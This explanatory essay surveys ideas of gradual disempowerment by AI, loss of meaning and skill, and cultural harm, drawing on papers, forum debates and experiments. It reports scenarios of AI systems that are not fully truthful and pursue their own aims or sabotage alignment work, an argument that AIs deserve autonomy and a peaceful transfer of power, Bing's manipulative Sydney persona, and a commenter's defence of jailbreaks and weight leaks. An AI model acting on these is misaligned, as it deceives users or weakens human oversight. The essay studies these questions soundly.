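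People may also lose influence inside government. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes politicians who still make the formal decisions but rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Officials may come to regard human judgement as slow or as a security risk. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts this prediction and mostly welcomes it, arguing that if the AI is well aligned, insisting on human decisions would be like letting a ten-year-old make them.

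### Why failure in one system weakens the others

The changes that made the tax necessary in the invented economy would also make it harder to pass. The owner now has 87% of all income, up from 36%, and can spend some of it on campaigns, lobbying and newspapers. The other 99 have less money than before, and they cannot usefully go on strike because employers hardly need them.

Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen on a large scale. Companies that profit from replacing people will use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in their favour, which will make them wealthier still. AI may also give governments new ways to influence what citizens believe, which would make it harder for citizens to organise. The paper makes a parallel argument about culture, in which AI takes over producing what people read and watch. In this scenario, the voters and customers whom people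 usually expect to keep companies in check both become weaker at the same time.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that a slow process gives people time to notice and respond, with help from capable AI. It also asks how the people at the top would lose their power. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. If alignment works, truthful advisers will warn them of what is coming, and a group that small, dealing with one another year after year, ought to be able to cooperate. The notes offer an explicit guess that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite solved alignment are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

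The objection is strong against the claim that everybody loses. But a few dozen people could protect themselves very well without protecting anyone else, so the objection is less reassuring for people outside that group.

The notes also include a scenario meant to be the most convincing case for a loss of power that extends to the people at the top. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs of countries. Their AI systems do not seek power, but they are not fully truthful and spend some resources on their own aims. People who use these systems heavily get ahead and come to believe that an AI is entitled to its own projects. They prefer assistants that play down the danger. Cautious people start fewer AI businesses, so their share of the economy shrinks.

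This version requires AI to remain slightly misaligned for many years. According to the notes, this is doubtful because people could set millions of very capable systems to work on alignment. Either the systems would be honest enough to make progress, or they would sabotage the work, which would be the familiar danger of AI seeking power.

### Humanity, most people or one person

Much of this disagreement is about whose power is being lost. Kulveit and colleagues mean humanity's power. According to the notes, a more likely outcome is that most people lose power to a few others, which would be a disaster for them but would leave human beings in charge. A third use of "disempowerment" describes a single user who hands over so many decisions to a chatbot that their own judgement weakens. Researchers have begun to look for signs of this in chatbot conversations.

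Lack of political influence and reliance on AI for judgement can occur separately. A dictator with obedient AI could rule a country whose citizens have excellent judgement but no influence, while many people in a democracy with a fair distribution of wealth could ask an AI assistant how to vote.

What people mean by disempowerment affects what they want done. In one forum discussion, a commenter who mainly feared the rich and powerful argued that jailbreaks (tricks that get around an AI system's safeguards) and leaks of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are not bad, because they spread power more widely. Someone who mainly fears that humanity will lose control of AI would normally want to prevent both.

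Outside the AI debate, "disempowerment" often describes a feeling. *Disempowering the public* (Tinline, 2026) describes British voters who feel they have little power over their everyday lives and have formed their own rough theory of who does have it. This feeling matters politically whether or not it is accurate, but it is an unreliable indicator of power. For example, someone who types one sentence to an AI assistant and gets back a research report may well feel more powerful than ever. In one way she is, because she can now obtain reports she could never have written. But she has contributed very little to their content, and if a report is about which candidate to support, the assistant may have influenced her vote more than she realises.

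### What counts as gradual disempowerment?

The phrase "gradual disempowerment" quickly became popular, and people soon disagreed about what it meant. One participant on a forum for AI safety researchers complained that many people use it for any scenario in which humans lose power slowly, while many readers take it to mean the specific mechanism in the paper. More deeply, he worried that people with quite different fears would seem to agree. He suggested "disempowerment which is gradual" for the broad meaning. Another participant replied that people will always read an ordinary phrase literally, whatever its inventors intended, and can clear up misunderstandings as they arise.

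*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) cites Kulveit's paper but attributes disempowerment mainly to a different mechanism, policy myopia, which is the habit of dealing with visible crises while neglecting slower dangers. On Sahoo's account, systems that reward attention push governments from one emergency to the next, and the emergencies use up the money and experts that prevention needs. Eventually nobody is left who could challenge the AI's recommendations. In a simulation, people's capacity to govern declines beyond recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with some standard safeguards. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The account does not require the claim that states look after people because they need their labour.

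Even the people who coined the phrase do not use it in only one way. About a year after the paper, one of its authors listed ten ways of thinking about the idea, and admitted to still not having everything clear. Several of the ten are close to the paper:

- AI companies are openly trying to replace human labour, and people may gradually disappear as a result.
- Companies and governments pursue targets such as profit and GDP, and do not care about people for their own sake.
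- Competition has no natural stopping point, so people will hand decisions even to AI that they do not trust.

Others connect disempowerment with much older complaints. It may be another name for the faults of capitalism, although the author points out that communist governments have killed their own citizens by the millions. It may be part of a "meta-crisis", in which poor collective decision-making causes most modern problems. It may come from information technology that reduces life to measurable targets, in which case it began long before modern AI. Or it may be evolution, with AI as the fitter competitor. A similar reading uses "Moloch" for situations in which competition forces everyone to pursue money or power until they forget why they wanted it.

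The ninth reading places gradual disempowerment on a scale with AI that seizes power, with careless handovers somewhere between the two. The last reading is deskilling, in which people lose their abilities because they rely on AI. The author says many people now take this to be the main point of gradual disempowerment, but does not fully accept the concern or see why it must lead to total disempowerment. The paper's argument does not depend on deskilling, because even a perfectly skilled accountant loses influence if nobody will pay for human accounting.

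A commenter on the list thought that many of these problems would be better described as "human safety problems". The author had compared AI to a button that pays a million dollars and warms the Earth by a tiny fraction of a degree each time somebody presses it. The commenter observed that if AI systems were pressing such a button, we would call it a safety problem and try to take away their power, but when people press it, we talk about keeping people in power. The label "disempowerment" suggests protecting human influence, while "human safety problems" suggests finding out why people use their influence so badly.

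### The objection from the aristocracy

Barnett (2025), in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, questions whether preventing human disempowerment should be the goal. He distinguishes violent disempowerment, in which AI takes power by force, from peaceful disempowerment, in which people willingly transfer power through law and trade. He objects to the first but thinks the second might be good, partly because AI systems may have interests that deserve moral weight.

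In a comment under Kulveit's summary, he drew a comparison with the aristocracy, which lost influence as a result of the Industrial Revolution. Few people regard that as a tragedy. Individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, because the economy grew, and most other people gained. Similarly, people might own a shrinking share of a much richer world and live better than they do now.

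Research on British aristocrats partly supports him. Bond and Morton's *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* examines the estates that hereditary peers left at death and finds that their economic decline began only after the First World War. By then Britain had been industrial for generations, and the House of Lords had lost its power to veto most laws. Peers evidently stayed rich for a long time while the basis of their power was weakening. But their share of the country's wealth shrank over the twentieth century, as it did for other rich people.

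One of Kulveit's co-authors uses the same aristocrats as a warning. They owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, but most of the new wealth still went to other people. If a group with those advantages could not keep its position, ordinary workers have little reason to expect to keep theirs.

Others asked Barnett what people would have left to trade once AI did everything better. He answered that they would have property, and that retired people already live comfortably on savings and investments. He responded to the worry that AI could take this property by arguing that any individual is already helpless against the rest of humanity, but the law protects them, so most people do not live in fear. A critic asked whether chimpanzees could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their forests.

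The critic also suggested that AI would manage capital better than people and so would eventually own nearly all of it. Suppose AI systems begin with 1% of the world's capital and earn 10% a year, while people own the other 99% and earn 5%, and everyone reinvests everything. The AI systems would own half after about a century, and people would own less than 1% after two centuries. By then, however, people would be more than 17,000 times as rich as when they started. Both sides could cite this result in support of their view.

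Which of them is right depends on what people want to buy. Vast wealth would buy medicine and entertainment, which an advanced economy can produce in almost any quantity. It might not buy farmland or a lake, because both are limited and the other bidders would have over a hundred times as much money. So an economy could grow enormously and still leave people short of what they need to live. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that AI could help people avoid this by investing on their behalf and earning them the same return as any other investor. That works only if the AI is loyal and people keep the right to replace it.

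*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* is much more pessimistic than Barnett and somewhat more pessimistic than Kulveit. It treats the gradual transfer of power as the default outcome even if each AI follows its user and developer, and considers it unlikely that people would survive for long afterwards. The example of the aristocrats offers limited reassurance, because the people who replaced them needed the same air, food and climate, so even a hostile government had no reason to make the country uninhabitable.

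Barnett's peaceful kind of disempowerment also depends on people giving up power freely. In Kulveit's argument, a firm that refuses to replace its staff with AI goes out of business, so its owners may not be agreeing freely. If the transfer is permanent, people born afterwards never get a chance to agree to it.

### Is power valuable in itself?

If power is only a means to other things, people who have everything they want lose nothing by giving it up. On that view, the reason to keep power is that circumstances may change, just as a tenant with a kind landlord still wants a lease.

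That protection matters more when the loss is permanent. Suppose, for illustration, that whoever holds power treats people well, but each year there is a 1% chance that this ends for good. The chance of it ending within a century is about 63%. A person who expects to live another ten years might accept the risk, but someone thinking about their grandchildren probably would not. Someone who was sure that the good treatment could never end would not need the protection.

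Many people would object even then. Two towns could have equally healthy, rich and cheerful residents, but in one the residents can change how the town is run, while in the other a wise and kindly system runs everything and they can never overrule it. Someone who knows that daily life is the same in both and would still rather live in the first town values power, or at least self-government, for its own sake. Similarly, some contributors to the forums think a future is good for humanity only if people remain free to grow and become more capable, with no permanent limit on how much they can matter.

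*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that letting something better make decisions could be an improvement. A patient who lets a surgeon decide how to operate has arguably gained control over her health. But she chose the surgeon, and she can refuse the next operation. Even people who care more about good decisions than about power have reason to keep the ability to take power back, because otherwise they must be certain in advance that the system will keep deciding well.

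### The country and its assistant

In the invented country where most adults use the same assistant, humanity has not lost power in any obvious way. People still run the government and the companies, and nothing in the case suggests that wages have fallen or that the state has stopped depending on taxpayers. Kulveit's mechanism has therefore not begun, although someone using "gradual disempowerment" in the broad sense might well apply the term here.

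The developer, by contrast, holds power over its users, even if it has never used it. For instance, it could change how the assistant answers questions about pensions and so influence the advice that 60% of adults receive on the same morning. With fewer clubs, users may also find it harder to organise a complaint, because they know fewer people to organise with.

An AI assistant can increase or reduce an individual's power. A man who gets replies to his official letters because the assistant helps him write them has gained power over the officials who used to ignore him. A woman who now trusts the assistant over her own guesses about tax has also gained power, provided that the assistant is right. But someone who cannot decide whether to change jobs without asking it has lost power over their own life.

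A small change in the ministries would bring the country closer to what Kulveit and colleagues describe. Suppose officials received ever more letters in the same fluent style and started using the assistant to read and answer them. The man would still get his replies, probably faster. But no official would have read his letter, and if the assistant misfiled his complaint, the minister might never learn that people like him were unhappy.

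## What words exist for the loss of meaning, purpose and skill?

People can keep their influence, income and health and still come to feel that little they do matters, or lose skills they once had. The economist Marinescu, in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson’s article*, treats income, happiness, and meaning and purpose as related but distinct parts of wellbeing. Even if a government replaced every lost wage, people might therefore still lose other things they got from their jobs. Philosophers and AI researchers have several terms for such losses, each referring to the loss of a different good.

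### Ikigai risk

*Ikigai* is a Japanese word for a reason or purpose for living. It can refer to the feeling that life is worth living or to the activities that produce it, such as teaching, gardening or looking after a dog. In *Introducing the concept of ikigai to the ethics of AI*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy coined "i-risk" for scenarios in which people, and possibly other minds, can no longer pursue their own ikigai. They meant it to complement "x-risk" (existential risk) and "s-risk" (the risk of futures with suffering on a vast scale).

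A later paper by Ziesche and Yampolskiy, *Mapping the potential AI-driven virtual hyper-personalised ikigai universe*, explains how AI might bring this about. They expect AI to eliminate many jobs in writing, design, music and photography, which some people treat as their reason to get up in the morning. These people could carry on in their spare time, but Ziesche and Yampolskiy think they would be frustrated when a machine produced far better work in far less time. Much of the case for i-risk depends on this prediction about how people will feel.

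Grey and Segerie describe a more extreme version, in which AI surpasses people at every meaningful activity and leaves them safe and comfortable but without direction. The original definition also covers smaller cases, such as a single illustrator who loses both her work and her sense of purpose.

Ziesche and Yampolskiy propose more AI as the remedy. A system would learn what a person enjoys and build virtual activities to match. A doctor without patients could treat simulated ones, and someone who loves languages could learn one the AI invented for her. The two authors distinguish this from passive entertainment, which they think can lead to addiction. Grey and Segerie ask whether artificially preserved meaning can satisfy people at all. The remedy also fits poorly with the diagnosis. If a painter loses her reason to paint because AI paints better, it is unclear why a doctor would find purpose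 in treating simulated patients whom the same AI could cure instantly.

### Achievement gaps

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm are concerned with credit for what one does. They use "achievement gap" for a loss of opportunities to achieve things through work, which they consider an important part of what makes work meaningful. They judge an achievement by four things together:

- how valuable the result is;
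- how far the person's own actions produced it, as opposed to luck;
- how much effort, time or other commitment it took;
- whether the person did it voluntarily.

Automation can leave many workers with less to count as their own achievement, because it produces good results that owe little to them. Their position is slightly like that of a man who finds a gold coin while digging a pond, who has not achieved much even if the coin is valuable. In a warehouse where software plans every route, the person who collects the goods may walk for miles but no longer does the planning, which once took skill. Even the people who build a system may get less credit than one would expect. The engineers behind AlphaGo, the program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, did not think of its winning moves.

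Danaher and Nyholm use "achievement gap" for cases in which something good happens and nobody clearly deserves the praise. They present it as the reverse of a "responsibility gap", in which a machine does harm and no person is clearly to blame.

Automation clearly creates some gaps of this kind, but it is much harder to show that it leaves people with fewer chances to achieve things overall. A translator who hands routine contracts to AI might have time to finish a dictionary she could not otherwise have completed. Danaher and Nyholm themselves consider whether people could find achievement in teams or outside work. But a worker who used to design furniture and now watches a machine make it may not be consoled by being part of a team.

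### Moral deskilling

"Deskilling" is an older word that sociologists used for what happened to machinists when factories bought automated tools. Vallor (2013) applies it to moral judgement in *The Future of Military Virtue*. She draws on Aristotle, who thought people acquire virtues by practice. Someone becomes honest by telling the truth many times, and in doing so learns whom to tell, when and how. A person who means well but lacks this practice will often misjudge these things. If machines take over the decisions on which people would have practised, the skill may fade in those who have it and never develop in anyone else.

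Vallor writes about soldiers, who need skill in judging when force is justified and when to hold back. She thinks they could lose this skill even if they supervise an automated weapon and can stop it. That seems plausible, since watching a machine decide gives a soldier much less practice than deciding. Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, extends the idea to AI decisions in general and defines moral deskilling as losing skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice.

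Vallor gives two reasons to regret deskilling: workers may lose pay, independence and bargaining power, and the skills may be valuable in themselves. Many people would be sorry if nobody could make a chair by hand any more, even if factories made perfect chairs. She thinks the case for regretting the loss of moral skill is far stronger.

She says that whether a given technology deskills anyone is an empirical question that depends on how people use it, and that computers have so far freed many office workers from filing so they can do more demanding work. She also mentions the fear in the 1920s that the telephone would isolate people and ruin their capacity for moral interaction. Professions complicate the question further because good conduct in them depends partly on institutions. A young doctor with little moral experience may still act well in a hospital where senior colleagues review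 difficult cases.

### Decline of autonomy

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, defines autonomy as a person's capacity to determine the course of their own life, from their own motives and without external control. He builds on the idea of gradual disempowerment and fears that people will lose their autonomy even if AI acts in their best interests. His argument makes four assumptions:

1. People have autonomy, and no reward can make up for losing it.
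2. AI will become more intelligent than people at a wide range of tasks.
3. People will hand over more and more decisions, until deciding for themselves makes no sense because it only gets them worse results.
4. Institutions will come to prefer AI's decisions and resist human ones.

Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a court takes away someone's right to run their own affairs and gives it to a guardian. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021. Her father controlled her money, work and daily schedule, although she was well enough to perform on world tours for much of that time. Krook uses her case to illustrate how disempowering it is for someone to have all their decisions made for them, even for their own good.

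But a court imposed the arrangement on Spears, and she had to ask a judge to end it. Someone who asks an assistant what to cook can ignore the answer. The comparison therefore depends mostly on the fourth assumption. It would apply if, say, insurers refused to cover patients who rejected the treatment an AI had chosen.

The claim that no reward can compensate for lost autonomy is also too strong. Krook cites insurance data in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers, and many people would give up driving for that added safety. He then imagines a car that refuses to take its passenger to a friend's birthday party because the roads are wet. This is a different loss, because the passenger no longer decides where to go. People can give up many small controls, as bus passengers do, and still direct their own lives.

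His third assumption works best for decisions with a right answer that doesn't depend on who chooses. An AI might well pick a better pension for somebody. It might also pick a better husband, by some measure, but most people would want to make that choice themselves.

### Does being outperformed make an activity pointless?

I-risk, and to a lesser degree the achievement gap, depends on the inference that if AI does an activity better than people, doing it loses its point for them. This follows only if the point of the activity is its result or being the best at it.

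Chess is evidence against the inference as a general rule. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and phones now play better than any human, but millions of people still play because they want the contest, and stronger machines don't spoil it. Amateur sport is similar. People run for pleasure even though bicycles and thousands of other runners are faster, and most people have never been the best at anything they enjoy.

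Lee Sedol is an exception. He retired from professional Go in 2019 because, he said, he could no longer be at the top even if he became the number one. Being the best player was evidently a large part of why he played. AI took that away from him and a handful of others at his level, but not from casual players.

Paid work is harder because an employer mostly pays for results. A bookkeeper may love balancing accounts, but if software does it better and more cheaply, she will probably have to do it as a hobby. She might still enjoy the work, but she would lose her wages and the knowledge that somebody needed the accounts. Some customers will pay extra for human work, as they do for handmade furniture, but this is unlikely to save many bookkeepers' jobs.

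Scientific discovery may be the hardest case, since the aim is to learn what nobody knows yet. A mathematician who proves a theorem a week after an AI does may understand it just as well and enjoy the work just as much, but she has added much less to human knowledge than if she had proved it first. If AI always proved theorems first, mathematics might survive mainly as something people study and admire, like Latin poetry. Many mathematicians would still find it worth doing, but it would no longer be the career they had chosen.

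In his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom imagines a "solved world" in which technology can do every practical task and people have all they need. The smaller problem in this world is the loss of paid work, which he calls "shallow redundancy". In "deep redundancy", much of what people do in their free time becomes unnecessary too. There is less reason to exercise if a pill keeps you fit, or to study if a device can put the knowledge in your head.

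Bostrom thinks a good deal would remain. People could still feel pleasure, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could adopt artificial purposes, much as a golfer accepts the rule against carrying the ball to the hole. They would also have ties to other people and to traditions, some of which require them to act in person. For example, a man who promised his dying brother that he would look after the garden would not keep the promise by sending a robot, however well it gardened.

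These examples show that some purposes would survive perfect technology, but they do not show that those purposes would be enough. Someone who has spent thirty years as a surgeon may find golf a poor substitute. Much probably depends on whether a society takes the remaining activities seriously. People who grew up in a solved world might also judge them quite differently from people who had watched their professions disappear.

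### Experiments on skill and judgement

Skill is easier to study than purpose. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, in which experts get worse because they stop practising, from never-skilling, in which novices never become good. In most of the recent experiments, people learn or practise something for an hour or less, so the results are more informative about novices than about experts.

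In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues report randomised trials with 1,222 people. In the first experiment, adults in the United States worked through 12 fraction problems online, some with an AI assistant that would give them the answer on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the control group, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. They also skipped 20%, compared with 11% in the control group.

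That gap probably overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed about 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, because weak participants in the AI group could pass with the assistant's help. They acknowledged the flaw and corrected it in a second experiment by testing everyone before the assistant was available. Among the remaining 585 people, the AI group solved 71% of the later problems and the control group 77%, an effect size of 0.20. The difference in how often the groups skipped problems could have been due to chance. They also report losses in reading comprehension.

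In the second experiment, results varied with how people said they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Later problems solved | Later problems skipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, with no assistant | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the assistant, so asking for answers may not have caused the damage. Those who ignored the assistant solved more problems than the control group, and a tool they didn't use is very unlikely to have made them better at fractions. Part of the difference may therefore come from the kind of people in each group, although their scores beforehand were similar. Participants' pay also didn't depend on getting the answers right, and an apprentice whose job is at stake might try harder when the assistant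 is taken away.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 software developers who had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Half could use an AI assistant for the tasks, and everyone then took a quiz without it. According to the trade site PPC Land, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, an effect size of 0.74. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

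Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and identified six ways of using AI. In three of them, developers stayed mentally engaged, for example by asking for explanations, and their average quiz scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, averages ranged from 24% to 39%. Only 26 people had the assistant, so each pattern describes a handful of developers. They also took the quiz right after the tasks, and a developer who kept using the library for a month might catch up. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, points out that people will need these skills to catch errors and oversee AI.

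Other trials have not found this loss. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without ordinary AI tools. Students with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards, and the advantage lasted at least a week. AI access made little difference to the quality of their essays. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that access to an assistant did not significantly reduce learners' later unaided performance. The assistant gave complete solutions only to learners who explicitly asked for them. Feedback that prompted learners to think about their own thinking made them ask for fewer answers and improved their unaided performance, while a reward had no effect on either.

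The results are easier to reconcile if AI's effect on skill depends on how much of the thinking people hand over. A student may learn more by asking AI to explain a topic than by reading a book, but she misses the practice if she asks for the answer to an exercise. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly distinguishes how often people ask AI for help from how much effort they still make on their own. This explanation fits the trials fairly well, but they differ in so many other ways that it remains a hypothesis.

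Evidence on experienced workers is weaker. Budzyń and colleagues found in 2025 that doctors at four Polish clinics detected precancerous growths in about 28% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI, and in about 22% of those they did without AI afterwards. The study covered real clinical work, but it wasn't randomized, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the drop. Krook cites a Microsoft survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. But people don't judge how hard they think very reliably, and the survey can't show whether the confidence or the reduced thinking came first.

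These studies measure problems solved, test scores, tumours found and reported effort, not meaning or purpose. A developer who scored 50% on the quiz may enjoy his job more because he spends less time on code he finds dull, while a pianist could keep all her skill and stop seeing any point in playing. Evidence of deskilling is therefore not evidence of ikigai risk. It doesn't show moral deskilling either, since fractions and programming libraries involve very little moral judgement.

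### Should the state protect meaning?

Even if better studies found that AI left many people without purpose, many liberals would object to the state trying to supply it. The philosopher John Rawls is associated with the view that reasonable people disagree about what makes a life worth living, and that the state should not use its laws to favour one answer. A ministry that promoted choirs and handwriting because they are meaningful would imply that a contented video-game player lives badly, and it might be wrong.

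One reply is that the state can protect the conditions people need to choose how to live without choosing for them. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that autonomy requires certain mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Raz rejected strict neutrality, but a neutral state can accept much of his list, since people need these things however they decide to live. Krook quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that human nature is "not a machine to be built after a model" but a tree that needs to grow, and adds that citizens without autonomy cannot vote freely. If Krook is right, even a neutral state needs citizens who can form their own views about the good life.

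This reply supports action on skill and autonomy more easily than action on purpose or achievement. Schools can teach children to reason and write without AI and leave them free to use it as adults. A state can keep a community hall open, but it cannot give people a purpose or credit for work they didn't do.

An official could also stretch the reply to justify restricting any assistant that gives answers too readily, since almost any habit affects a person's ability to choose. Such restrictions would protect some people's practice but hinder others who only want their tax form done. How much restriction is reasonable depends on how large and lasting the loss of skill is, which experiments of an hour or less cannot establish.

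### The country and its assistant

In the invented country, these terms apply to different people. A conductor whose choir has closed for lack of singers has lost the activity that gave her a purpose, so Ziesche and Yampolskiy's definition of i-risk describes her well, but no machine conducts better than she did. Her singers stayed at home, and some may have talked to the assistant for company, which raises the separate concern of emotional dependence.

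A man who asks an AI assistant to write his speech for his daughter's wedding has at least a small achievement gap. The guests laugh and cry in the right places, and he feels slightly awkward when they congratulate him. A man who uses the assistant for letters to the tax office probably doesn't feel this awkwardness, because he wanted a reply and wasn't hoping to be admired.

Moral deskilling might affect a new supervisor who asks an AI assistant what to do whenever a colleague arrives at work drunk or in tears. The advice may be sensible every time, but after five years she may never have had to work out for herself when to be strict and when to be kind, and nobody will notice until the assistant gives bad advice.

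The case of the woman who can't decide whether to change jobs without asking the assistant is closest to what Krook calls the decline of autonomy. Unlike someone under a conservatorship, she is free to ignore the advice, but she has still lost the ability to make the decision herself.

To test for lost skill, an investigator could ask randomly chosen volunteers to give up the assistant for three months and then compare how well they write and make decisions on their own. The investigator would have to ask them about their sense of purpose, perhaps with the ikigai-9, a Japanese questionnaire that includes the statement "I think that my existence is needed by something or someone". The conductor would presumably have disagreed with that statement in the month her choir closed, but she might agree with it now if she has since come to feel that the assistant needs her.

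## What words exist for harm to culture?

When a choir closes, its conductor may lose her sense of purpose, and songs that only the choir sang may disappear. Losing the songs is a harm to culture, and it can outlast everyone in the choir.

Researchers who study how cultures change use the word broadly. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *Machine culture*, define culture as information that can affect people's behaviour and that they pick up from other people. This covers songs and paintings, but also recipes, table manners and beliefs about how to raise children. They describe cultural change in terms of three processes, which a folk song illustrates:

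- Variation is the existence of different versions. One singer adds a verse, and another slows the tune down.
- Transmission is the passing of a version from person to person, as when a grandmother teaches the song to a child, who may misremember a line.
- Selection is the process by which some versions become more common, perhaps because they are catchier or because a famous singer prefers them.

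### Machine culture

Brinkmann and colleagues use "machine culture" for culture that machines generate or mediate. The term is neutral, and their list of possible effects includes gains as well as losses. They argue that AI matters because it is changing variation, transmission and selection at the same time.

Go is a good example of a machine adding variety. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a person would choose one time in 10,000. Professional play, as rated by a program stronger than any human, had hardly improved since 1950 but improved suddenly after the match. Players adopted some of AlphaGo's moves and invented others that neither they nor AlphaGo had played before.

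A chatbot takes part in cultural transmission when it explains a recipe or teaches a language. Some people have used language models to help revive nearly extinct languages. But language models represent a community poorly when there is little text from it to train on, so if someone from a small community asks a chatbot to polish an essay, the essay may lose the features that made it local.

Selection was the first of the three to change, because search engines and social media feeds were selecting what people see long before chatbots could write. For instance, X's recommendations of whom to follow mostly helped users who were already popular. People also select among machines when they choose one assistant over another or rate an assistant's answers.

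People do not always keep what machines invent. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* describes an experiment in which people imitated an AI's solutions, which were better but unintuitive, and later learners did not adopt them. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) reports that people did understand and preserve a machine's strategies when, among other conditions, the strategies were easy enough to teach and visibly successful.

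### Culture that no longer needs people

Kulveit and colleagues include culture in their argument about gradual disempowerment. They treat ideas and practices as competing to spread. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, while others spread like parasites, by exploiting people's weaknesses. Both kinds have always depended on people to carry them, so a way of cooking that keeps people healthy tends to spread, and a belief that ruins every community that holds it tends to disappear with those communities. Kulveit and colleagues regard this dependence as an imperfect guardrail against the most harmful kinds of culture.

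A culture that kills its members normally dies out with them, but AI could remove that limit. For example, a sect that tells its members to stop eating would not normally last long. If AI agents wrote its sermons and recruited for it online, it could outlive its members and keep finding new ones. A printing press could copy the sermons, but people still had to write them and want others to read them.

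AI might change cultural selection by favouring whatever AI systems can easily understand and pass on, even if people get little from it. It might also speed up cultural change, which could be dangerous even if every system produced only what people like. A system could test thousands of versions of a conspiracy theory in a day and keep the one that people find hardest to resist, while people's defences would develop as slowly as before.

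In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, human culture flourishes but matters less. They compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America today. Artists in those cultures use modern tools to make elaborate traditional work and reach wider audiences, but the cultures remain marginal in their countries. They do not think this outcome would obviously be bad in itself, but people would be less able to steer their culture away from harmful habits. In the severe outcome, people no longer understand most culture or benefit from it, and some become recruits in ideological battles between networks of AI systems.

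Much of this depends on AI being a participant in culture and not just a tool. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) summarises a different view from Farrell, Gopnik and others (2025), who consider large AI models closer to markets, bureaucracies and the printing press than to intelligent agents, because the models summarise and reorganise what people have already made. If they are right, history is a better guide than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, because markets and bureaucracies also produce results that no single person chose, and societies have centuries of practice at restraining them.

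*An Evolutionary Framework for Culture* (2012) objects to explaining culture by natural selection at all. People think ideas over and deliberately change them before passing them on, whereas a strict Darwinian account treats people as passive copiers. The Go players who went beyond AlphaGo's moves fit this objection well. The objection is a weaker answer to the worry about AI, because people who leave the thinking to an assistant will change less of what they pass on.

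The imaginary sect would also need somebody to pay for its computers. People could stop the sect by switching the computers off, unless AI systems controlled enough money to keep themselves running. The argument about culture therefore depends partly on the argument about the economy.

### Memetic capture

Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, gives this kind of harm a name of its own. The work is a position paper for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, so it argues for a view and reports no experiments. Sahoo defines memetic capture as a process with these features:

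- AI agents progressively displace the ways in which communities produce, select, pass on and argue about culture.
- Culture no longer mainly serves human flourishing or responds to what people prefer.
- People can no longer recognise the displacement.

Sahoo describes three forms of displacement. In production displacement, AI makes stories, music and pictures so cheaply, and fits them so closely to each person's taste, that human artists lose their audience and income. In selection displacement, algorithms determine which works and ideas reach people. In participation displacement, people talk to AI companions, tutors and therapists about matters they would once have discussed with one another.

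Sahoo considers participation displacement the most profound, because people develop their values by talking and arguing with others. A teenager who discusses religion only with a chatbot may well arrive at sensible views, but no believer or doubter will have learned from her, and she won't have had to live alongside someone who disagreed.

These forms of displacement can occur separately. A country might have excellent novelists whose readers find all their books through an algorithm, or teenagers who confide only in chatbots but listen to human bands that their friends recommend.

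Sahoo's boldest claim is that cultural disempowerment makes itself hard to notice. People notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop mattering. But culture shapes what they want, so a harmful change in culture may feel to them like a change of taste. Sahoo concludes that societies can't rely on complaints, boycotts or elections to correct the problem and need protections in place before culture is captured.

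### Can people notice the loss?

There is some truth in Sahoo's claim that people may never feel the loss, since someone who grows up with AI friends may not miss human ones. But Sahoo sometimes makes the stronger claim that people cannot recognise the loss, which is much harder to defend.

Sahoo's examples don't support the stronger version. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody and manipulative character called Sydney. Users shared their conversations with it and newspapers reported them, which put Sydney into the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now make other companies' models behave similarly. Kulveit and colleagues cite Sydney as an early case of culture that spreads partly because machines reproduce it easily, and say it did little actual harm. Sahoo calls it memetic capture on a small scale. But people noticed Sydney almost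 immediately, and companies now usually adjust their chatbots to prevent such behaviour, so Sydney doesn't meet Sahoo's own definition.

Social media, which Sahoo treats as the nearest precedent, has a similar problem. People have complained for years about addictive feeds and online radicalisation, so they could evidently recognise the harm, though their complaints may have come too late or achieved too little.

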